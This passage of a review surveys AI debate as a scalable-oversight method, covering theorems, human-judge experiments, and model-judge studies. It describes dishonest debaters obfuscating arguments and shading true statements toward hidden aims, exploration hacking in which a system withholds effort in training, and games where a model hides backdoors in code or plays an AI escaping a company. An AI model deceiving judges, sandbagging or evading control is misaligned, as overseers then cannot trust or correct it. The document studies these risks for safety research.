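If every gate on the list followed from its inputs, the final value would have to be correct. So a false answer always leaves at least one bad gate for Bob to name, and a true one leaves none. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂ s bits, and the judge looks up three more. For any function f that a circuit of s gates computes, therefore,

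DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3,

where DQC(f) is its debate query complexity.

For a computation of about a million steps (s = 2²⁰), the judge needs at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Reading every step at ten seconds each, day and night, would take her about 121 days. At ten seconds per bit, the 23 bits take less than four minutes. A computation a thousand times longer would take her 340 years to read, but she would need only ten more bits.

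Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that debate cannot do much better than this. If an answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits. She can judge hard questions this quickly too, because Alice can write out the judge's own checking procedure and Bob can cross-examine it. If checking a debate over a million-bit question took n³ steps, the judge could read 63 bits instead of carrying out those steps. Only the judge saves work, since Alice still has to write out every step and Bob has to examine them.

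### What the judge still has to understand

The theorem assumes that everyone knows and agrees on the circuit, that the judge can check the last step, and that an honest debater can find the flaw. The first two assumptions concern the judge's comprehension, and the third concerns the debaters.

Suppose the manager wants to know whether the new refund code ever writes card numbers to the open file. Alice says it never does. Bob names a particular refund, in which the customer's bank rejects the payment, and says the code leaks the card number there. They now disagree about a single run of the program, which is long but fixed, and Bob can point to the step that copies the number. The manager has to confirm that the copied value is a card number and that it goes to the open file, which she can again do with a test refund.

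The judge could not be sure from the debate that it was about the right question. Suppose the agreed description of the system leaves out a nightly backup that copies the program's memory to another server. Alice can then win every debate honestly while card numbers still leak. The theorem takes the function f as given, just as Lean takes a theorem's statement as given. The judge also needs a reliable way to look things up. Irving and colleagues let debaters show her small parts of a question that is too large to read, but only if the debaters cannot fake those parts. Two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows her the coin.

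Many questions, such as whether a refund policy is fair, have no agreed circuit. For these, theorists model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers the small questions the debate reduces to. The theory then guarantees that the verdict follows from the judge's own answers, so if she answers a small question wrongly, the verdict may be wrong too.

This matters most for questions whose smallest step still needs expertise. Say an AI system recommends an operation, and the debate narrows down to whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. A radiologist may see the answer at a glance but be unable to break that judgement into steps a layperson could check. Voudouris and colleagues list "expertise-limited verification" as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision.

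Debate still helps here if the judge can call in a radiologist, who has to look at only one shadow instead of the whole case. Sometimes the debaters could also split the step further by teaching the judge what tumours look like, though this would make the debate longer. But if no person can judge the step and nobody can split it, more capable debaters won't help her get past it. In principle, then, with debate, what she can decide is limited by the difficulty of a question's hardest unavoidable step rather than the difficulty of the whole question. For the refund code, that is a large gain. For string theory, the gain could be large or zero, depending on whether disputes between string theorists end in calculations or in a trained sense of which approximations to trust.

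### Flaws that neither side can find

The third assumption is that an honest debater can find the flaw. The PSPACE result guarantees this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the game about primes, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and working that out for large numbers could take longer than anybody has.

In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes described the resulting failure as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains that a dishonest debater can, with little effort, produce an argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute. For example, suppose N is the product of two 1,000-digit primes, and Alice claims that N is itself prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into a thousand ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick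 test to show that N is not prime, but the test does not produce a factor. He knows that one of the thousand claims is false but does not know which one. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into another thousand, and he has to guess again.

Bob could win this debate by showing the judge his test. In less clear-cut subjects, his reasons for doubting Alice may be as hard to explain as her argument. If the judge then rules for Alice whenever Bob can't name the flaw, Alice can always win with a false argument that is long enough. If the judge instead accepts Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, even a true one.

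An early remedy, doubly-efficient debate, gives guarantees for debaters with limited computing power, but only for a narrower class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) goes further by not requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice may then pick a sub-claim and argue that his estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that one in the same way. In the example, Bob can say 99.9% for every range, which is the honest estimate if he knows that one range in a thousand is false but not which one. Alice cannot easily show that any of these estimates is badly wrong.

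But this only works if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates hardly change the conclusion. Alice's argument about N is unstable. A claim that depends on a thousand independent sub-claims all being true has a 37% chance of being true if each is 99.9% likely, and a 90% chance if each is 99.99% likely. No human judge could tell 99.9% from 99.99% at the end of a debate. So the protocol requires Alice to find a stable argument but doesn't refute obfuscated arguments of this kind, and some true claims may have no stable argument. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether people can make unstable arguments stable, as error correction makes unreliable computers reliable.

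The protocol also requires Bob to have more computing power than Alice, by a certain factor. Its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so trained debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. The guarantee is also only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues consider this harder to achieve in training than a game where honesty is each side's best play whatever the other does.

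No protocol helps if the debaters don't try. In *exploration hacking*, a system holds back its best arguments during training so that training cannot reinforce them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out what else must be true for debate to support the claim that a system is safe to use. Their post on the sketch lists a solution to exploration hacking among the key assumptions, and limits the case to low-stakes uses inside a company, where a few mistakes are acceptable and training can continue during use. An average-case guarantee suits that setting, but not a plan that people can carry out only once.

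### Arguments that survive a mistake

Li and colleagues (October 2026) keep the requirement of stability but get a stronger guarantee from it. In their example, an AI system does research in social science. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. She says that two-thirds of them do. If fewer than half really do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of the ones she counts in her favour. Bob doesn't have to know which papers are bad. If he picks one of the papers she counts at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her.

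If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one misdescribed paper is enough to overturn her argument, and Bob may have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and Alice then loses immediately.

The measure of sensitivity is ρ, the *fractional block sensitivity*. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is ρ. If errors do overturn the conclusion, and Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. In simple cases, ρ is the number of supporting sub-claims divided by the number that would have to be false.

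| What Alice claims | Errors that would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it, and a majority decides | 17 | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it, and a majority decides | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are right | 1 | 99 |

A debate may have to go down several levels, because whether a paper is correct itself depends on sub-claims. After d levels, Bob's chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so the debaters would have to repeat the debate about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of exposing a lie. Each repetition ends in one human judgement. Checking all 99 sub-claims at every level would take about 9.5 billion judgements. The 3,000 judgements are far fewer than that but far more than 23 bits, mostly because Bob cannot locate the error himself.

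Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given argument, no protocol can do substantially better than ρᵈ if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Better protocols would have to use knowledge of how people reach their judgements. In computer science, using knowledge of how the black box works has produced much stronger protocols, but the researchers think it implausible that the same methods would work on people.

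The protocol suits claims with many separate lines of evidence. It does much less for the refund code, because the claim that no line leaks card numbers is false if one line in six thousand does. One wrong step likewise invalidates a mathematical proof, and one instance of deception disproves the claim that an AI system won't deceive its developers in any situation. Bob can often find the bad line of code by searching, and people can check proofs with Lean, but neither remedy is available for the claim about deception.

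### Judges with blind spots

All these results also need the judge's answers to be good. One way to allow for mistakes is to assume that she is noisy but right more often than not, so that asking her repeatedly averages out the errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives a doubly-efficient protocol for such a judge, in which settling one disputed human judgement takes 192d² log 100 samples. Since d is at least 150, that is at least about 20 million answers. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than practice requires, but a short debate may still need a large number of human answers.

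Asking a judge the same question again does not help against *systematic* errors, because she makes them every time. The *Cognitive Science* page of UK AISI's research agenda lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes. In his 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving suggests assuming that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones.

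Even a small ε is dangerous, because the debaters influence which question the judge answers. Suppose she is wrong on 1% of the small questions, and Alice can steer the debate to any one of 300 of them. If the errors are scattered at random, there is a 95% chance that she gets at least one of the 300 wrong. A debater who knows her weaknesses could then mislead her in nearly every debate, even though she is 99% accurate on average. An honest opponent can point out the mistake, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) replies that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. In response to Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone would set ε. The answer depends on whether ε is measured on questions that come up by chance or on those a debater would choose.

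In a talk called *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute suggests replacing the judge with a jury as a partial remedy. Carro and colleagues report that he, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata developed the argument in a 2026 paper on judge hacking in recursive debates. The idea goes back to an eighteenth-century theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that the jurors choose between two options, are equally competent, are more often right than wrong, and decide independently. If eleven such jurors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right nearly 99% of the time.

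The theorem works in reverse on a question that exploits a shared bias. If each of the eleven jurors has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than any single juror. A debater who can choose the question will choose one like that. A jury's protection therefore comes from the variety of its blind spots, not the average accuracy of its members. If, on every question a debater can reach, fewer than half of the jurors share the error, the majority is always right.

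Juries made of AI models seem especially likely to lack that variety. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of model judges overlapped so much that the best single judge beat the panel. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so nine judges are equivalent to two when r is about 0.44. Human jurors from different backgrounds may do better, but Voudouris and his co-authors leave open how diverse a jury must be, whether its members should deliberate before voting, and whether to mix people with AI models. Voting also does not supply understanding that every juror lacks, so a thousand laypeople looking at the scan still could not read it as a radiologist would.

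### True statements that serve another purpose

Even if every debate ends in the right verdict, the debaters still decide which true things to tell the judge. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, which appeared in September 2026, Holland, Zhu and Xue of the Australian research agency CSIRO study a debater that wants to win and also wants something else. They give it the objective

U = Φ + λΨ,

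where Φ is its success in the debate, Ψ measures some hidden aim, and λ is how much it cares about that aim. If many arguments would win, the debater can pick the one that serves Ψ best at little or no cost to Φ.

In the refund case, for example, Alice wants the shop to switch to a different payment company. She can defend the new code truthfully and illustrate every point with a time the current company's service failed. The manager approves the code, which is sound, and ends up believing that she needs a new payment company.

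Holland and colleagues worked this out for the protocol with a noisy judge. Alice has to state the probability of each step in a computation, and the judge rules against her only if a disputed figure is off by at least 1/(4d), which is at most 1/600. Within that margin, she can shift every figure slightly in one direction. The information this reveals about a hidden matter grows with the square of the shift, so each step reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A longer debate can let Alice reveal more, even though the extra length adds almost no work for the judge.

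They propose that the opponent also check a sliding window of recent rounds for a consistent bias in one direction. Shading too small to notice in one figure becomes noticeable when fifty in a row are off in the same direction. This gives the judge some extra work and limits only the kind of shading they modelled. It would catch a consistent bias in Alice's figures, but not her choice of examples about the payment company, because each example is accurate.

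## Experiments with human judges

The theory of debate assumes that the judge usually answers the last small question correctly. Experimenters can check how well real people do this. They take a question whose answer they know, give a judge two possible answers, and let AI systems or other people argue about them. The judge picks one, and the experimenters count how often she is right. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

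Experimenters need a baseline for how often judges choose the right answer. One baseline is the judges' accuracy before they read any arguments. Another is *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Experimenters usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human approval, where nobody argues against the answer.

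Experimenters also need a capability gap between the judge and the systems. They usually create one by letting the debaters read a text that is hidden from the judge, a setup researchers call *information asymmetry*.

### Judges who could not read the story

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates between people on hard comprehension questions about long stories. The debates did not make judges more accurate, either when each side argued once or when each side had two turns. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story but hid it from the judge. Debate did better than consultancy when people argued, but the group found no benefit when language models did.

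Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from the judges, and found a clear benefit from debate between models. The stories were science fiction, roughly 5,000 words long. They trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, debated each question for three rounds, using at most 900 words in total. Either could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

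The judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% with a consultant, and 88% with a debate. Readers with the whole text had scored 89% on questions of this difficulty. But Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so their judges probably did somewhat worse than people who could read the story.

Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. The researchers then read the transcripts of the sessions that judges got wrong. In debates, judges most often erred because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, the most common cause was the judge's failure to get the important quotations out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

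### What a quotation cannot supply

Both kinds of mistake come mostly from missing information. The judge never saw a particular sentence in the hidden text. If someone had quoted it to her, she could have understood it as well as the debaters did.

The gap between the shop manager and the coding system is different because it includes expertise as well as information. Suppose a debater quotes the line of refund code that copies card numbers to the open file, and a program confirms that the quotation is exact. The manager has the information but still can't tell what the line does. She needs an explanation, and then has to decide whether it is right. The hidden-story experiments leave out that decision because every dispute about a story can end with a passage that any reader can check, which is close to the ideal case in debate theory.

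The experiments also depend on the program that verifies quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is correct, and the judge couldn't find out. They also acknowledge that stronger systems may differ from people in reasoning as well as in what they have read. Carro and colleagues cite the same objection from a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, who argue that far more capable systems will probably exceed people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so an experimental gap should ideally come from several abilities at once.

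Researchers at New York University tried to create a gap in understanding by using five judges who could not program, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs, one of which GPT-4 had made up. The judge had to decide which output was right, using a search engine and the help of either two debaters or one consultant. The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project in that form.

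The main problem was the AI systems. On easy questions they did not argue competently enough for the wrong output, and on harder ones both sides made too many mistakes. For the second pilot the researchers switched to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, which refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading the judge. They removed those hints and gave the wrong side a falsified record of what the program did at each step, but this made little difference.

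Judges did so well with consultants that the researchers considered the test invalid. If a lone system defending a wrong answer can't fool the judge, the experiment has no gap for a dishonest system to exploit, and a good result for debate would prove little. For the same reason, the researchers did not count the pilots as evidence against debate. Their check also applies to other experiments, such as Khan and colleagues' study, where judges reached 78% accuracy with consultants. This suggests that the consultants were only moderately good at misleading them.

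### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges in the hidden-story experiments had no reason to prefer one answer beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They screened 650 people for their beliefs about COVID-19 and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true or false. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued with citations from reference sources, and the judges could question them.

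Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. In a direct comparison, the ten-point difference between the two protocols was very unlikely to be chance. Most of it came from judges with mainstream views, who gained about seven points from debate and lost about seven and a half from consultancy. Among the sceptics, debate finished 4.7 points ahead, which could easily be chance.

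A single consultant could talk many judges out of the right answer. In 140 sessions, a judge who began with the right answer met a consultant who argued for the wrong one, and the judge kept the right answer in only 49.3% of those sessions. When the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched to it 74.7% of the time, so the truth had some advantage. Against a consultant who argued for the wrong answer, judges with mainstream views kept 39.5% of their right answers, while sceptics kept 60.9%.

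Consultancy also left judges with a poor sense of how much they knew. A *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a person's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their confidence after consultancy was a worse guide than always saying 50%.

### When the system is usually right

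The consultants in these studies were wrong half the time, and nobody would buy a coding system that unreliable. In *open consultancy*, the system argues for the answer it chooses. A judge who always defers to it is right exactly as often as the system is, and an assistant that helps her judge should make her right more often than that.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) tested open consultancy with 106 British freelancers. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew that it was usually but not always right. After reading its answer and argument, they spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Half of them also had a list of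 research questions, written by GPT-4, for checking its answer.

The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than a person who accepted every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took a failure to find evidence against the answer as evidence for it, a form of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One freelancer, answering a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

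The list of suggested research questions was not much help in finding the errors. Experts reviewed those for the twelve answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth.

The freelancers did not defer to GPT-4 completely, since they moved less towards its answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But their accuracy does not show how many wrong answers they caught. A score of 74% could come from someone who catches 26% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones, and it is only a point below what someone would score by accepting every answer.

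An earlier test by the same researchers, with 192 participants, included very short debates. It used an older model, GPT-3.5, which scored 75% alone. People who talked with the model scored 69%, and people who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%. The short debates may have helped a little, but people still scored lower than the model alone.

Bowman and colleagues had a more encouraging result in 2022, when people who talked with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suspect that, on the factual questions, people simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

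Suppose a judge knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses on the rest, which gives her 65% accuracy. The model is right 75% of the time, including on the questions she does not know. If she defers to the model on those, her accuracy is 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%. This is better than either would do alone, even though she has not caught any mistakes by examining an argument. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, the same strategy gives 99.3%, so she adds only 0.3 percentage points.

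The transcripts fit this explanation. On the factual questions, people who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who ended up wrong, and those who sent none did best. But harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people were deferring. The researchers found no such pattern on questions about long stories, where prior knowledge didn't help.

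Recchia and colleagues know of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which a scalable oversight protocol beat open consultancy. They did not test stronger protocols, such as debates over several rounds, and do not take their own results as evidence against them.

### Ten technologies and 507 judges

Carro and colleagues had far more judges than these other studies, and wanted people who knew little about the subject and whose opinions were wrong about half the time. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including controlled nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote a true general statement and a false one, followed by ten pairs of narrower statements, with one statement in each pair consistent with each general statement. The false general statement about supersonic aircraft was that people had not built any that fly reliably. One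 narrower pair was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

Each judge took part in only one session. She chose between the two general statements, then between two narrower ones, and rated her confidence in the second choice from 0 to 100. She then read a debate or questioned a consultant. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer Anthropic model, argued for three rounds in turns of at most 100 words. Each copy had to keep to the general view behind its answer. The judge was told not to look anything up. After the debate or consultation, she chose between the narrower statements again.

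The judges in the debate group started with 41.3% accuracy, which is below chance. The researchers had balanced the group so that about half of the judges held the false general belief, and had written the false narrower statements to fit that belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built supersonic aircraft will find it hard to believe that a government banned them. The 45 judges with the false belief were right 20.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the 47 judges with the true belief.

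After the debate, 57.6% of the judges were right. Of the 54 who began wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, and of the 38 who began right, 4 (11%) switched to the wrong one. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Of the 39 judges who began wrong, 16 (41%) switched to the right answer, and of the 41 who began right, 18 (44%) switched to the wrong one. Judges who heard a consultant changed their minds about equally often in either direction, yet the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

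Judges who start below chance can improve without learning anything. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%. In the end, 53 of the 92 judges (57.6%) were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

The evidence is stronger when the groups are combined. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question. Across all three groups, the 324 judges' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a final score that random guessing would match only about once in a thousand tries. So the debates probably did help, but by about ten points rather than sixteen.

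The paper tests each group of human judges only against its own starting point and reports no direct test of debate against consultancy. If the two protocols were equally good, a difference as large as the one between 57.6% and 48.8% would arise by chance about a quarter of the time with groups of this size. The difference in gains, +16.3 points against −2.5, would arise about 3% of the time, but that figure is not adjusted for the many other comparisons in the paper. The consultancy group also had more judges with the true belief than with the false one, 48 against 32, which partly explains its higher starting point. Rahman and colleagues' direct comparison is therefore better evidence that debate helps people more than consultancy does.

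Debate helped judges with the false general belief most, raising their accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4%. These judges had the most room to improve, and they were still less accurate than random guessing. Another group read a debate about one narrow question and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues think this suggests that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

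### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the judges had answered individually, the researchers sorted the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took a majority vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any human protocol in the study.

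The confidence weights account for little of that, since weighted voting got 47 of 72 groups right (65.3%) and a simple majority got 45. The vote itself does about as well as the jury theorem predicts. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time.

The weighted vote's average accuracy after the debate combines 86.1% for groups where most members held the true general belief with 44.4% for groups where most held the false one. Voting therefore worked badly for groups with a shared mistake, as the theory of juries predicts. An overseer usually could not tell which kind of group she had, because that would require knowing the answer.

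Discussion among human judges did not improve their accuracy. Groups of two to four judges talked for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one human judge discussed the question with two language models, the human judges' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance. Language model judges gained less reliably from debate than human judges did.

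### Results across the two kinds of gap

| Study | Judges | Who argued | What made the gap | Unaided, or before | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | People | Hard questions on long stories | – | – | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | People | Hidden story | – | Worse than debate | Better than one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | 21, trained | GPT-4-Turbo | Hidden story, verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
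| New York University pilots | 5 non-programmers | GPT-4-Turbo, then Claude 3 Opus | Programming skill | – | Too high for a valid test | Project dropped |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68, opposed beliefs | GPT-4o | Knowledge, sources and prior beliefs | 63% before debate, 61% before consultancy | 60% | 70% |
| Recchia and colleagues, earlier test | 192 | GPT-3.5 | Expertise in law, surgery and Lojban | Model alone: 75% | 69% | 73%, one turn |
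| Recchia and colleagues, main test | 106 | GPT-4 | Expertise in law, surgery and Lojban | Model alone: 75% | 74%, or 73% with research questions | Not tested |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 in all | Claude Opus 4.5 | Unfamiliar technology, prior beliefs | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy | 49% | 58% |

Debate helped most when judges lacked only access to a text and could trust the quotations from it. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges scored 28 points higher with a debate than without help. Debate added about 7 points in Rahman and colleagues' study. In Carro and colleagues' study it added 16 points, or 10 when the study's three groups are combined. When judges lacked a skill, as with code or surgery, nobody has yet shown a clear gain.

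The results may differ for reasons other than the kind of gap. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, while Carro and colleagues' judges each saw one short debate. None of these studies varied the kind of gap while keeping the judges, debaters and debate length the same. Carro and colleagues' judges also faced little gap in understanding. They could follow every sentence about supersonic aircraft but could not check which debater's facts were true. A study of understanding would need questions on which the judge had all the relevant facts and still could not tell what followed from them.

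### What these accuracies would mean for an approval

A moderately accurate judge can be more useful if their confidence helps show which answers to trust. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy in debates rose from 88% to 94% when they kept only answers that judges were at least 75% sure of, which covered 65% of the questions. Among Carro and colleagues' judges, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when they kept only answers with a stated confidence of at least 85, but these were just 27.6% of the answers.

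At a gate, an overseer could therefore approve only the outputs she is sure are good and reject the rest. The table shows the effect, assuming that she judges good and bad outputs equally well and that 1% of outputs are bad before review.

| Judges and rule | Bad outputs approved | Good outputs approved | Bad share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, every answer | 12% | 88% | 0.14% |
| Khan, at least 75% sure | 4% | 61% | 0.06% |
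| Carro, every answer | 39% | 61% | 0.63% |
| Carro, confidence of at least 85 | 7% | 21% | 0.34% |

The online shop wanted its manager to catch 95% of bad changes. If Khan and colleagues' judges approved only what they were sure of, they would meet that standard but refuse about 40% of good outputs. Under the same rule, Carro and colleagues' judges would come close, catching 93% of bad outputs, but would refuse 80% of good ones. Few shops would accept that many refusals for long, and a reviewer under pressure to approve more would start letting through outputs she was less sure of.

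The rule also depends on how well judges' confidence matches their accuracy, which varied between studies. Khan and colleagues' judges tended to be underconfident. Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. The freelancers who checked GPT-4 grew more confident in its wrong answers.

Real approvals would probably go worse than the table suggests. A judge in a debate experiment knows that one of the two answers is wrong, whereas the manager doesn't know whether there is a flaw in the refund code, which usually has none. The manager is more like the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study, who expected the system to be right and interpreted the evidence in that light.

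A dishonest system could also choose where to mislead a judge, whereas the debaters in these studies defended positions the experimenters had assigned. Carro and colleagues say their results therefore describe the average case, not the worst case. Khan and colleagues add that their debaters had been trained in ways that incline models to honesty, so debate may work less well with models that deceive.

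No study has tested judges against a system that knows more than every human expert. Like sandwiching, these experiments needed people who already knew the right answers, such as people who had read the whole story or specialists in surgery.

Mathematics may offer a way past that limit. Experimenters could take claims that a program has proved or refuted but that no mathematician has yet understood, have mathematicians judge debates about which are true without seeing the program's verdicts, and then score their judgments against those verdicts. This would test only claims that can be stated exactly.

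## What happens to accuracy as the gap widens

To find out how accuracy changes with the capability gap, experimenters have to vary the gap and keep everything else the same. They can't make a person less able by a chosen amount, but they can replace one language model with a weaker one, so most studies of the gap use a weak model in place of the human judge. Model judgements are also cheap to collect. For their experiments on debate, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models.

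*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of this kind. It used nine sets of two-answer questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judge was one of four models, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

When only the debaters could read a text, judges did better with a debate than on their own, but worse than judges who could read it. On mathematics, coding and logic, where judges saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped a somewhat weaker judge slightly or not at all. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

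Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. A lone consultant convinced the judge equally often whether that answer was right or wrong, so the judge's approval was no evidence that the answer was right. When an opponent argued against the answer, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

More capable debaters modestly improved judges' accuracy, including that of a weaker judge. A wider gap between debaters and judge therefore need not make the judge less accurate, provided both debaters become more capable.

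### What a model judge leaves out

Carro and colleagues gave model judges the same technology debates that had helped people, without telling the models what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
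| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were too large to explain by chance. The models probably knew most of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from a debate.

To make the models more like mistaken people, the researchers instructed some of them to hold one of the false general beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under this instruction fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, whereas people who held the false beliefs had improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. The researchers also told the model to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues suspect that the two instructions conflicted. A model that keeps giving wrong answers may only be following the instruction to hold the false belief.

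Debate may work best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in capability to Claude Opus 4.5, the debater, and Gemma may be too far below it. But people improved, even though they presumably know less about these subjects than Gemma does. People and models therefore don't fit on a single scale of capability. Experiments with models can show how accuracy changes as one model becomes more capable than another, but only experiments with people can show the level at which a person would fail.

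### Ratings for overseer and overseen system

Engels and colleagues tried to chart the effect of the gap using up to 14 language models. They measured each model's general capability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The scores ranged from 1103 to 1377. In each game, every model played as the monitor against every model as its opponent. The researchers used the win rates to calculate two Elo ratings for each model, one as a monitor and one as an opponent, and plotted both against general capability.

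One test of the theoretical model's assumption that ratings are flat, then rise, then go flat again used programs written by AI models. The programs played a game in which two players take turns counting upwards by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. The ratings roughly followed the assumed shape, levelling off once the AI models had found the winning strategy.

The four games that represent oversight are more complicated. In *Mafia*, the monitors are five villagers who try to identify a hidden enemy by discussion and voting. In *Debate*, the monitor is the judge. In *Backdoor Code*, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In *Wargames*, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company and another tries to stop it. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the system escaped.

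| Game | Overseen system's rating as capability grows | Overseer's rating as capability grows | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Nearly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

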